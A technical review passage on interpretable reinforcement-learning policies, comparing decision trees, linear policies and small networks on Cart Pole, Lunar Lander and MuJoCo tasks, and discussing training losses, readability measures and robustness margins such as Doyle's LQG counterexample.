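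Weighting actions by their advantage can help a policy imitate an expert when many actions are equivalent. An action's advantage is how much more reward it would earn than the expert's usual behaviour. Dispoto and colleagues add a term to behaviour cloning that rewards actions for their advantage. In their pole-balancing task, several of the 100 actions push equally hard because the force is a repeating function of the action's number. Plain cloning penalises the policy for picking a different action from the expert's even when the effect is the same, but the advantage term does not. Linear policies trained with this term earned more reward and varied less than those trained with plain cloning. On Mountain Car, where small errors do little harm, plain cloning was enough.

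### The closest imitator may earn less

Even a perfect fitting procedure can choose the wrong tree. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, use a problem small enough to check by hand. The agent moves on a two-by-two grid. Once it reaches the goal, the bottom right cell, it stays there whatever action it takes and earns a reward of 1 at every step. Episodes start in each cell equally often. A tree with one test solves the problem by moving right from the left-hand cells and down from the right-hand cells.

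Suppose the expert takes the same route but chooses "left" once it is in the goal, where the choice makes no difference. Four episodes of 100 steps, one from each cell, give these records:

| Cell | Expert's action | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | right | 1 |
| Top left | right | 1 |
| Top right | down | 2 |
| Bottom right (goal) | left | 396 |

The expert uses three actions, but a tree with one test has only two leaves. The tree that moves right from the left-hand cells and left from the right-hand cells matches 398 of the 400 records, and no other tree of this size matches more. But an agent that follows this tree from the top row moves back and forth there forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the tree's average return is 49.75. The tree with the highest average return, 99, matches only four records.

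DAgger doesn't solve this. When it runs the faulty tree for another four episodes, it records the top right cell 100 times and the goal 199 times, so "left" is still the most common label in the leaf that the two cells share.

VIPER should avoid this problem by giving records from the goal a weight of zero, since a mistake there does not reduce the return. In the experiment, VIPER almost always found the best tree when the expert broke ties between equally good actions at random. Both VIPER and DAgger did worse when the expert always took the first action on its list, which usually made it choose "left" in the goal. The expert's estimates of future return were probably not exact enough to give the goal records a weight of zero.

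Vos and Verwer describe a related problem in larger tasks. A small tree often cannot follow the expert's whole route, so it never reaches some of the states the expert visits, but imitation still uses some of the tree's few tests on them. A tree trained to maximize return could instead take a simpler route that needs fewer tests.

### What hardening a soft tree throws away

Training a tree directly avoids the errors that can come from imitating an expert, but an ordinary tree provides almost no useful gradient. The choice of which observation to test has no gradient because it is discrete, so a node can test the angle or the velocity but not a blend of the two. The soft trees described in the previous section avoid this problem, but converting them to ordinary trees after training can ruin the policy.

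A soft tree for Cart Pole that Marton and colleagues print shows what goes wrong. Its first test outputs

1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = 0.99 − 1.14x − 0.30ẋ + 0.94θ + 0.11θ̇,

where x is the cart's position and θ the pole's angle. If the cart is at the centre and nothing moves, the output is 0.73, so one half of the tree supplies 73% of the action and the other half 27%. Hardening keeps only the largest weight, which belongs to the position, and the test becomes "is x less than 0.87?" Near the centre the answer is always yes. The half that supplied 27% of the action no longer has any influence, and the test ignores the pole. The same thing happens at every other test in the tree.

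Marton and colleagues call the resulting drop in return "information loss". They measure it with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. The average d between the trained policy and the readable tree was 3.1 for hardened soft trees, 3.4 for distilled trees of depth 5, and 2.5 for distilled trees of depth 8.

### SYMPOL

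To avoid this loss, Marton and colleagues developed SYMPOL, which keeps the tree hard throughout training and uses approximate gradients, like the ICCTs in the previous section. Unlike an ICCT, it stores a separate threshold for every observation variable in each test. Each leaf holds a fixed action, and PPO trains the tree with an ordinary neural network as the critic.

Hard trees are unstable to train because a change to the first test moves many states to branches whose tests were tuned for other states. As training goes on, SYMPOL therefore uses larger batches and collects more experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. Early updates are quick and noisy, which helps exploration, and later ones are steadier. In Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which extends this work, each of these measures raised the return, but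 using a separate network as the critic helped most.

The table shows returns after one million steps, averaged over five training runs with five test episodes each. SYMPOL's trees and the soft trees have a depth of 7. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part arm.

| Policy | Cart Pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car, continuous | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
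| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
| Soft tree, hardened | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| MLP | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

SYMPOL did about as well as the network on Cart Pole, Acrobot and Mountain Car. On the pendulum it scored 132 points below the network, a much smaller gap than for the other readable trees. On Lunar Lander it did better than the other trees but still fell short of the score of about 200 that indicates a successful landing.

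The results also depend on the algorithm that trains the tree. With A2C, an older and less stable method than PPO, SYMPOL's return fell to −502 on the pendulum and 58 on Mountain Car. The network's return on Mountain Car fell from 95 to 0, so the tree beat it there only because the network's training failed.

A tree of depth 7 starts with 255 nodes. Some tests are redundant because an earlier test settles the answer or the threshold lies outside the observation's range. Marton and colleagues removed these, which left an average of 50.5 nodes, or about 25 tests and 26 leaves. The average per task ranged from 23 nodes on Mountain Car to 79 on Acrobot. The distilled trees had 60 nodes at depth 5 and 292 at depth 8. The Mountain Car tree is easy to summarise. It pushes in the direction of motion and mostly uses the car's position to decide how hard.

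Marton and colleagues warn that SYMPOL may not be ideal for tasks governed by physical relationships. Tests on single observations work better for categories, such as whether the next square contains lava. In one grid game with such categories, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and the neural network scored 0.76.

Marton's thesis describes further limits of the training method. The gradient indicates whether a test uses a suitable observation, but not which observation to try instead, so the search is partly trial and error. Each extra level doubles the size of the tree, which makes depths above 10 difficult. This is a problem for tasks that need one long chain of tests, because the method must store a full tree to represent a single deep branch.

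### Letting the agent build the tree

SYMPOL fixes the tree's maximum depth before training. In 2021 Topin and colleagues proposed a method that lets the agent build the tree as it acts. The method turns the original task into one where, at each step, the agent can either take an ordinary action or test an observation against a threshold. Kohler and colleagues used the four-cell grid to find out why this method often fails.

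In the new task, the agent sees only a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate, which start at 0 and 2. If the agent is in the top left cell and tests whether x is at most 1, the answer is yes, and the bounds on x narrow to 0 and 1. If it then moves right, the bounds reset and it has to test again. An agent that always tests x first, then moves right after a yes and down after a no, is following the best tree of depth 1. Its test is the tree's test, and its moves are the leaves.

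A test takes up one step and earns a reward ζ, which the researcher chooses. In the goal, an ordinary action earns 1, so if ζ is 0.5, a test there earns half a point less. A larger ζ encourages bigger trees. In this grid, the tree with one test is the best tree when ζ is between 0 and 1. At ζ = 0, the agent does slightly better by never testing, because testing takes up every second step. At ζ = 1 or more, it does at least as well by testing forever.

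The agent must not see its real coordinates. If it could, it would have no reason to test anything, and its policy would not be a tree. Kohler and colleagues point out that this makes the new task a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent must act without knowing the full state. A tree corresponds to a policy that has no memory and always responds to the same bounds in the same way. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, even with complete knowledge of the task.

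The returns in the new task show two more difficulties. These are for ζ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99:

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Tree with one test | 74 |
| Test forever | 50 |
| Always move down | 50 |
| Move right or down at random, without testing | 98 |

The random policy does best because it soon reaches the goal from any cell and never uses a step on a test. A method that allows random policies therefore tends to favor them over the tree. No single policy is best from every cell. From the top right cell, always moving down earns 99 and the tree only 74, but always moving down never reaches the goal from the left-hand cells.

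The same bounds can describe several cells, and how often each cell occurs depends on what the policy does elsewhere. Changing one action can therefore change the value of all the others. This is a problem for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

#### What reinforcement learning found

Kohler and colleagues tried three standard algorithms, including Q-learning, and an "asymmetric" version of each that uses the real coordinates during training to improve its estimates. They tested 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, with 100 runs for each. The most common result was a tree with no tests, which repeats one action forever. At ζ = 0.5, nearly every Q-learning run produced such a tree. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and one other algorithm found the best tree more often, but still not reliably.

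They then fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings for each algorithm, with a million steps per run. Q-learning found the best tree in 3% of runs. It succeeded in 50% of runs on the original grid, where it only had to find a good policy of any form, and also in 50% when the agent could make tests but still saw its real coordinates. The extra actions therefore don't explain the failures, and the hidden coordinates are the likely cause. These percentages include runs with poor settings, so they help compare the tasks but don't show how often a well-tuned run would succeed.

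As a further check, a classification task has the agent label four points with one of two colours, and it may test a point's coordinates before answering. After each answer the next point is chosen at random, whatever the agent did. The mix of points behind each set of bounds therefore doesn't depend on the policy's other choices, so the task is equivalent to one without hidden information. The same kinds of algorithm consistently found the best tree.

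On Cart Pole, Kohler and colleagues repeated the original experiment with trees of depth 2 or less and a maximum return of 200. They ran each method 20 times.

| Training method | Most frequent or typical tree | Best tree |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tree, with PPO | 12 | 175 |
| Building the tree, with deep Q-learning | 9.5 | 160 |
| Imitating a network | 185 | 200 |

Imitation learning produced a tree with a perfect score, so trees of this size can represent a policy that solves this task. The trees that score 12 fall short entirely because of how they were trained.

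Kohler and colleagues recommend using imitation, or directly training trees with a fixed structure, instead of trying to overcome the hidden information. The evidence is a reason to avoid Topin and colleagues' method, but not direct training in general. SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly without hiding the state from it, did better than imitation on Cart Pole and the pendulum.

### How much of the loss comes from training

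The SYMPOL experiments give a lower limit on the loss caused by training, although the paper does not calculate it. SYMPOL's trees of depth 7 averaged −323 on the pendulum. A tree of depth 8 can represent any policy that a tree of depth 7 can, so the best tree of depth 8 must score at least −323. The distilled trees of depth 8 scored −854, which is 663 points below the network. Training therefore accounts for at least 531 of those points.

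The next table applies the same reasoning to every task. It compares the average return of each kind of tree with the best average return of any tree that was no deeper.

| Task | Distilled, depth 8: loss against the MLP | Due to training, at least | Hardened soft tree: loss against the MLP | Due to training, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 24 | 24 | 372 | 372 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 0 | 133 | 125 |
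| Mountain Car | none | – | 105 | 105 |
| Pendulum | 663 | 531 | 1,152 | 1,020 |
| Lunar Lander | 391 | 93 | 462 | 164 |

Each average comes from only 25 episodes, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large losses are clear enough. Training accounts for at least 80% of the loss on the pendulum, and for nearly all of the loss caused by hardening on Cart Pole, Acrobot and Mountain Car.

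The answer is less certain for Lunar Lander, because even SYMPOL's trees earned 298 points less than the network. Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree averaged 233 on the same discrete version of the task, so a tree with fixed actions can land, but that tree could have up to 1,024 leaves, while SYMPOL's can have at most 128. On the continuous version, pruned trees with 32 leaves averaged about 200. These results suggest that training causes most of the remaining loss too, but a small tree that lands reliably on the discrete version would be better evidence.

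Distilled trees lost about half the network's return on the walking robots, and nobody has found a much better tree of the same kind. The loss could come from the policy class or from how it is trained.

### Searching for the best tree exactly

A lower limit on the training gap says little about how large the representation gap is. Measuring that requires the best tree in the class, which Vos and Verwer find by giving the whole problem to a solver. Their main variables are the frequencies x(s, a), which count how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The return is then a simple sum,

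return = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a),

and the solver maximises it under these conditions:

- The agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, allowing for starting states and discounting.
- Each test uses one observation and one threshold.
- Each leaf holds one action.
- x(s, a) is zero unless the tree takes action a in state s.

The last condition connects the tree to the return, so the solver doesn't need an expert. As it searches, it calculates an upper limit on the return of any remaining tree. When the best tree so far reaches that limit, the solver has proved that no better one exists. The number of variables grows with the number of states times the number of tests, and in the worst case running time grows exponentially with problem size.

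Trees with seven tests came close to the best possible policy in 8 of the 13 problems. For these eight, the representation gap is small, so if another method does much worse, the main cause must be its training. The other five may have a real gap, but the solver did not finish all of its proofs, so it may have missed better trees for some of them.

#### Mazes of any size

For one family of problems there is a general proof. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider mazes with k rectangular obstacles in d dimensions, where the agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. They prove that an oblique tree can represent an optimal policy with a depth of order

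log k + 2ᵈ.

In two dimensions, the proof extends the sides of every obstacle into straight lines across the maze and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangles that are each entirely free or entirely blocked. Within a free rectangle, the agent can walk to any corner without meeting an obstacle. Mansour and colleagues prove that there is always a shortest route that goes first to a corner of the agent's rectangle and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal.

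The tree therefore first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones. It then compares the routes through the rectangle's four corners. The length of each route is the distance from the agent to the corner plus the shortest distance from that corner to the goal, which is fixed. Inside a rectangle, the distance to a corner is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates plus a constant, so one oblique test can compare two routes.

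With ten obstacles, up to 21 lines in each direction divide the space into up to 22 strips. Finding the right strip takes at most five tests in each direction, and choosing among four corners takes three more, so the agent needs about 13 tests to choose its route. Doubling the number of obstacles adds only about two tests. The 2ᵈ term is small in two or three dimensions but reaches 1,024 in ten.

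The title's claim that there is no trade-off depends on measuring a tree by its depth. A person can work out one action in about 13 tests, but reading the whole policy would take far longer, because the same maze can have 22 × 22 = 484 rectangles and the tree needs at least one leaf for each free rectangle. The proof also assumes that moves have predictable results, or at worst fail with a fixed probability and leave the agent where it was.

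Within those limits, oblique trees of this size have no representation gap in mazes, so any loss would have to come from training. Mansour and colleagues don't train the tree. Their algorithm builds it from a complete map of the maze. An agent that learns the maze by trial and error might still fail to find such a tree.

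## Does a more readable policy always earn less?

Mansour and colleagues proved that, in mazes, a readable policy need not earn less than any other. No such proof exists for most control tasks, and most experiments can't settle the question because they test only one kind of readable policy, often a decision tree.

The 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues that printed the nine-number Mountain Car policy also makes the broadest comparison between policy classes. They used trained neural policies from the Stable-Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection, as experts for simpler policies to imitate, using methods that include DAgger. The simpler policies belong to 15 classes: linear policies, five sizes each of ordinary and oblique trees (from 4 to 128 nodes), and four sizes of MLP with two hidden layers (from 2×2 to 16×16 neurons).

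The study produced about 40,000 policies for classic control problems (such as Cart Pole and Lunar Lander), the MuJoCo robots, and Atari games in which the policy observes the positions of objects instead of pixels. Only about 400 of them play Atari games, so the results for those games rest on much less evidence. Kohler has published a collection of the policies, the *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Zoo*, as short Python scripts that anyone can read.

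### Measuring readability with a clock and a file size

Because 40,000 policies are too many for volunteers to read, Kohler and colleagues measure how long a computer takes to calculate one action, as a stand-in for the effort of working it out by hand. They use the size of the policy's code in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Timing the policies as they normally run would be misleading. A person multiplies one pair of numbers at a time, but a numerical library multiplies whole matrices in a single call. Calling the library takes most of the time, so a network with 16 neurons per layer may take barely longer than one with two. Trees and networks also tend to run in different libraries, which would distort the comparison further.

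The researchers therefore rewrite every policy as plain sequential code, without matrix operations or loops. They write out every term of each weighted sum and turn each test in a tree into an "if". The three scores printed earlier for Mountain Car are a linear policy in this form. As a result, every extra multiplication adds to the running time and every extra weight adds to the size.

The next table counts operations and numbers for Lunar Lander, which has eight observations and, in its discrete version, four actions. The trees are assumed to be balanced.

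| Policy | Work for one action | Numbers in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, 8 leaves | 3 comparisons | 22 |
| Tree, 64 leaves | 6 comparisons | 190 |
| Linear | 32 multiplications | 36 |
| Oblique tree, 8 leaves | 24 multiplications | 71 |
| Oblique tree, 64 leaves | 48 multiplications | 631 |
| MLP, 4×4 | 64 multiplications | 76 |
| MLP, 16×16 | 448 multiplications | 484 |

The tree with 64 leaves needs far less computation per action than the 4×4 MLP, but it contains more than twice as many numbers. This is because a tree stores many paths and follows only one for each action, while an MLP uses all its weights every time. Trees therefore run faster, though a small MLP can take less code.

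### What the 40,000 policies earned

On classic control, small policies almost always matched their experts, and MLPs tended to do best. Matching the expert was harder on the MuJoCo robots. The policy class with the best compromise between return and readability varied by task, and was an MLP on Lunar Lander and a tree on Pong.

The Lunar Lander result fits the earlier evidence that a good policy there has to combine several observations. An MLP combines them in every neuron, but an ordinary tree has to approximate each combination with many separate thresholds.

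Policies that earn the same return can differ in how well they control the system. Cart Pole gives one point for every step that the pole stays up, so a policy that rocks the pole from side to side within the limits scores as much as one that keeps it steady. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the network holds the pole exactly upright, while a tree copied from it does not. The paper therefore also measures how far the pole leans and how often the force changes direction.

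#### The number of state variables

Kohler and colleagues also examined which task properties are associated with readable policies. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the two readability measures from these properties, and calculated how much each property contributes to the predictions. The number of state variables was the strongest predictor of both measures, with an importance of 81% for running time and 36% for code size.

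Policies that use weighted sums need more multiplications when there are more state variables. A linear policy takes six multiplications on Mountain Car but 102 on HalfCheetah, which has 17 observations and six motors. The first layer of an MLP and the tests of an oblique tree also grow with the number of state variables. Code size depends more on how many tests or neurons the policy has, which may be why the number of state variables predicts it less well.

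However, part of this result comes from using running time to measure readability. Each extra observation adds a term to every weighted sum, so running time rises even if people find the policy no harder to follow. An ordinary tree of depth 3, by contrast, makes three comparisons regardless of the number of observations. The large number of policies also adds less evidence than it seems to, because every policy for a given task has the same number of observations. Robots with more observations usually have more motors too, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

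An engineer who wants a readable policy should probably try to remove observations before choosing between a tree and a formula. If a linear policy for HalfCheetah could work with eight observations instead of 17, it would need 48 multiplications instead of 102.

### How far to trust the comparison

All 40,000 policies learned by imitation, so a low return may come from the training method rather than the policy class. On the pendulum, for example, SYMPOL trees trained directly on reward did far better than deeper trees that imitated a network. Training all 15 classes on reward might change the ranking.

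Imitation may also favour the MLPs. A small MLP has the same form as its expert, so it can reproduce smoothly changing actions, while the standard methods for fitting trees store one fixed action in each leaf. None of the 15 classes is a tree with a formula in each leaf, the kind that came closest to large networks in the experiments of Paleja and colleagues. The advantage of MLPs on classic control is therefore only over fairly basic trees.

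The researchers used default fitting methods rather than tuning them for each class, which probably hurt some classes more than others. Ordinary linear regression has an exact solution, but a 2×2 MLP can lose half of a layer if one ReLU neuron becomes permanently inactive during training. The MLP's low scores could therefore reflect a few bad runs.

#### Lower thresholds hide losses

On some tasks, Kohler and colleagues lowered the return that counts as success. (The thresholds they print for the two versions of Mountain Car also appear to be the wrong way round, probably by mistake.) The choice of threshold can decide whether a readable policy seems to lose anything, as the trees that Ringer and Tokic copied from networks illustrate:

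| Task | Threshold | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,800 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,500 | 1,815 | 3,917 |

Both trees pass their thresholds, although they earn about half as much as the networks. The HalfCheetah threshold comes from Gymnasium, which has none for Walker2d, so Ringer and Tokic chose 1,500. A robot earns 1,000 points by staying upright for all 1,000 steps, and it needs only a modest forward speed to reach 1,500. Passing such a threshold shows that the robot walks, which may be all an engineer needs to know, but it doesn't show how much return the tree gives up.

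#### A computer's effort and a person's

Nobody has checked whether the two measures predict how well people understand these particular policies. Kohler and colleagues found that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, such as that trees are easier to follow than networks. This supports the broad ranking of policy classes, but it doesn't show that a policy that runs twice as fast is twice as easy to understand, or even that people would notice the difference.

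Running time probably understates how much easier trees are to work out by hand, because a processor multiplies two numbers about as fast as it compares them. A person can see at once that −0.47 is less than zero, but needs a while to multiply it by 0.969.

Neither length nor running time reflects what the numbers in a policy mean. In *ReShap*, a tree for the game *Ms. Pac-Man* tests whether "feature 13" is at most 0.81. This feature has no known meaning and comes from a neural network that processes the image. A Lunar Lander tree that tests whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05 has the same length and takes the same time to run, but a reader learns much more from it. Ringer and Tokic similarly warn that people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if its tests are easier to understand.

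### When the simpler copy lands better

*ReShap* (2026) also compares policies on the discrete version of Lunar Lander. It trains networks with three standard algorithms and copies each network into a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression. The table gives each copy's return as a percentage of the original network's.

| Network copied | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
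|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The linear regression does badly in the last column because of how it chooses its action, so its results don't show that linear policies are useless here. It calculates a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action on a numbered list: 0 for no engine, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right. If a state is halfway between needing no engine and needing the main one, the result is 1, and the lander fires its left engine. The order of the list is arbitrary, so rounding a weighted sum is not a meaningful way to choose between the actions.

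Logistic regression avoids this by using one weighted sum per action, like the linear policies described earlier. It needs 36 numbers for this task. It earned more than the tree when copying PPO and DQN, and less when copying A2C.

The trees were also harder to read than the paper's illustrations suggest. The illustrations stop at depth 3 for legibility, but the reported returns come from the full, unpruned trees. For two of the three networks copied, a logistic regression with 36 parameters earned more than a tree too large to print legibly. The tree copied from DQN earned much less than the logistic regression even though it agreed with the network in more states (78% versus 73%).

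The 198.4% is less impressive than it sounds. If the crashing linear regressions scored about the same whichever network they copied, the DQN network earned only about a sixth of the PPO network's return. Even if the PPO network earned a very good 280, the DQN network would have earned about 49 and its copy about 97, far below the threshold of 200.

These results are compatible with Kohler and colleagues' finding that an MLP offers the best compromise on Lunar Lander, because *ReShap* did not test small MLPs. Both studies suggest that policies that use weighted sums suit the task better than ordinary trees do.

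### Simplicity as regularisation

A copy can do better than its expert if it leaves out some of the expert's mistakes. Statisticians call this regularisation, which means restricting a model so that it doesn't fit accidental details of the data.

Suppose the network's action in each state is the best action plus an error with variance σ², and the errors in different states are independent. Someone fits a linear policy with d numbers to the network's actions in n states. Averaged over those states, the squared error of the copy is then

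(misfit)² + σ² × d / n,

where the misfit is how far the best linear policy is from the best actions. The network's own squared error is σ².

For example, if the network's torque is wrong by 0.3 newton-metres on average, σ² is 0.09. A linear policy with four numbers, fitted to 1,000 states, keeps only 0.4% of this variance. If its misfit is 0.1, its typical error is about 0.10, a third of the network's. If its misfit is 0.5, it is worse than the network. A tree with 500 leaves averages only about two states per leaf, so it keeps about half the variance and gains much less from averaging.

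The assumption that the network's errors are independent is optimistic. A network that brakes slightly too late in one state usually does so in neighbouring states, and a linear policy trained to copy it will learn to brake late too. Regularisation removes errors that vary irregularly from state to state, but it doesn't remove consistent errors like this one.

Some theory supports the idea that a copy can safely differ from its expert. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a theorem that limits how much return a copy can lose, based on how far the copy is from the best policy in the states that the best policy visits. A copy that differs from a flawed expert may therefore be closer to the best policy and have a better guarantee. But the theorem requires smooth dynamics, rewards and policies, so it doesn't cover ordinary trees, whose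 actions change abruptly at every threshold.

#### Is regularisation the right explanation?

Ringer and Tokic think the discrete Lunar Lander tree beat the network it copied because the network had overfitted. That is possible, but the tree was not much simpler than the network. With 1,024 leaves, it could have up to 3,070 numbers, compared with 4,996 in a standard network with two hidden layers of 64. The tree may instead have done better because it removed random choices. In training, a PPO network picks actions at random according to the probabilities it gives them, while the tree always takes the most common action in each leaf. If the network still chose at random when the researchers tested it, the tree would have had an advantage unrelated to its size.

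The trees of Paleja and colleagues provide better evidence. On two traffic tasks, they got higher returns when each leaf could use only two observations instead of all of them. That gain must come from training, because the unrestricted trees could have represented the same policies. On Lunar Lander, where the extra observations were useful, the same restriction lowered the return.

A copy can also appear to beat its expert by chance, which can be mistaken for regularisation. If someone tests 100 equally good policies, and each measured average has a standard error of 10 points, the highest average will typically be about 25 points too high. With 15 classes and many runs of each, at least one copy will probably appear to beat its expert. Testing the chosen copy on new episodes corrects for this, as it does for the 32-leaf tree.

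Regularisation could therefore plausibly produce a gain when the network is mediocre and a simple policy can come close to the best policy. Lunar Lander with a weak expert meets both conditions. When the network already earns the maximum, as on Cart Pole, a copy can at best match it. On HalfCheetah, a simple policy seems to lose much more than regularisation could recover.

#### Restricting the network instead

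A network can have restrictions similar to those on a readable program without becoming readable itself. In an earlier study of the racing simulator TORCS, readable programs were slower than networks on the training tracks. They took 61 seconds per lap on one track, compared with 54 for the networks, and 158 seconds on another, compared with 109. But unlike the programs, the networks crashed on tracks they had not seen before.

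Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better on unfamiliar tracks because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for speed along the track. The networks' lap times on the two training tracks rose to 77 and 144 seconds, and most of the networks that learned to complete a training track could also finish the unfamiliar ones. However, only 13 of 30 networks learned the first training track, and only 4 of 15 learned the second.

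*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* extends this critique ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training conditions). It argues that a policy class can do well in new conditions if it contains a suitable policy and the training method can find it. In its three benchmarks, both programs and networks could represent such policies, but the networks needed changes to their training, such as fewer observations or a more cautious reward. An engineer who wants only the regularisation can make those changes and keep the network.

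## Are small policies more robust than neural networks, or less?

The racing programs finished unfamiliar tracks on which the networks crashed, but a new track is only one of the changes a controller can meet after training. Researchers test at least five kinds:

- new starting states, such as a pendulum that starts out spinning fast
- pushes, such as a knock while the rod is balancing
- sensor errors, such as a noisy or missing angle reading
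- altered physics, such as a heavier rod or a simulator that calculates motion differently
- new tasks of the same type, such as another track.

A policy can cope with one kind of disturbance and fail under another. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 robust training methods under 273 disturbances. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method targets did not reliably predict which ones it handled well.

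### Why simplicity might help or hurt

A small policy has fewer ways to fit incidental details of its training. A racing network that reads 29 sensors can learn to brake at a combination of readings that occurs at only one bend of one track, while a program that reads two sensors has much less opportunity to.

A simple policy may also respond more smoothly. With the balancing rule torque = −10θ − 2ω, an error of 0.02 radians in the measured angle always changes the torque by 0.2 newton-metres, unless the torque is at its limit. A ReLU network applies a different linear rule in each region of its input space, and under some of those rules the same error may change the torque far more.

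A small policy has less capacity to handle rare situations. For example, a linear policy for a walking robot has to use the same weights to walk and to get up after a fall, and the best weights for one may be poor for the other.

Simple policies are not always smooth, either. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a tree of depth 7 balanced an inverted pendulum for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, but its fixed actions made it jerky, as described earlier, and it kept switching the direction of its force. The paper's figure for how far the pole leans can't be right, because it exceeds the angle at which an episode ends.

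Robustness may depend on simple behaviour rather than a small number of parameters. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) trains policies to move in predictable ways. On six locomotion tasks, these policies kept more of their return than the alternatives under changes to the robot's mass, noise in its actions, or a little noise in its observations.

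### How much error a linear controller tolerates

Control engineers describe robustness to altered physics with margins. If every action has m times its expected effect, the gain margin is the range of m over which the system stays stable.

The pendulum shows what this means. A torque turns a two-kilogram rod half as fast as a one-kilogram rod, but both fall at the same rate. Doubling the mass is therefore the same as setting m to 0.5. Near the top, the balancing rule gives an angular acceleration of

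15θ − m(30θ + 6ω).

The rule pulls the rod back towards upright only if 30m is greater than 15, where m is 1 divided by the rod's mass in kilograms, so m must be above 0.5. If m is above about 6, the simulator's 20 actions per second are too few, and the rod overshoots further each time. The rule can therefore balance rods of between about 0.17 and 2 kilograms if they start close enough to upright. A similar calculation usually works for a ReLU network, using the single linear rule that the network follows near upright.

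The LQR controller, the best linear policy, has a general robustness guarantee when it observes the full state and acts continuously (Postlethwaite, 2000, in the email *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*). It stays stable if the effect of its actions falls by half or rises by any amount. It also tolerates a phase shift of 60 degrees, which roughly means that its corrections can arrive a sixth of a cycle late.

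A controller that acts at intervals has smaller margins, which approach these values as it acts more often. In the earlier example with x′ = 2x + u, the best policy was u = −1.62x. If the action is scaled by m, each step multiplies the state by 2 − 1.62m, so the state shrinks only if m is between 0.62 and 1.85.

#### Doyle's counterexample

Most real controllers cannot observe the full state. For example, they may measure an angle but have to estimate the velocity. If the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the best possible controller is LQG, which uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements and applies the LQR policy to that estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG has no guaranteed stability margins.

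The proof is an example with two state variables, which the blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w

Here w is a random disturbance, and the controller can measure only x₁, with some noise. Its action is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark the filter's estimates. The filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and expected values of x₁. The constant f is large if the reward penalizes deviations heavily, and d is large if the disturbances are strong. The filter assumes that m is 1.

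If the controller could observe both variables, it would be stable whenever fm is greater than 2. With estimates, it is unstable if m is greater than

1 + 1/(df).

A similar condition sets a lower limit. The table gives the stable range when d and f are equal.

| d and f | Full state: m above | Estimated state: m between |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.93 and 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.990 and 1.0001 |
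| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.9999 and 1.00000001 |

In the first row, a motor just over 1% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. In the last row, an error of about one part in a hundred million is enough.

This controller is small, readable and optimal, yet it fails at some values of m, so none of those properties guarantees robustness. A large network with memory that learned this task perfectly would take the same actions and fail at the same values. The weakness comes from optimising for a single value of m, and an engineer can reduce it by designing or training the controller for a range of values.

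### Robots that fall when pushed

Training conditions also matter more than policy size in the experiments of Rajeswaran and colleagues. Their linear and radial-basis policies earned high returns on the standard locomotion tasks, but only near the states they had visited in training. A small disturbance could make the walking robot fall, and it could not get up. The swimming robot could not turn back if something changed its heading.

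The standard tasks, with their nearly identical starts and early endings, never teach these skills. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore changed the tasks in several ways:

- Some of the walker's episodes start with the robot lying down, and the swimmer and the four-legged Ant start facing in random directions.
- Episodes no longer end when the robot falls.
- Some robots are heavier or have weaker motors.
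- The reward reflects the new goals. For the walker and the one-legged Hopper, it is the forward speed, minus 3 times the squared error in the body's height, minus 0.1 times the squared size of the action.

The height term rewards a fallen robot for getting up. On the modified Hopper, the robot learned to stand up and then hop forward.

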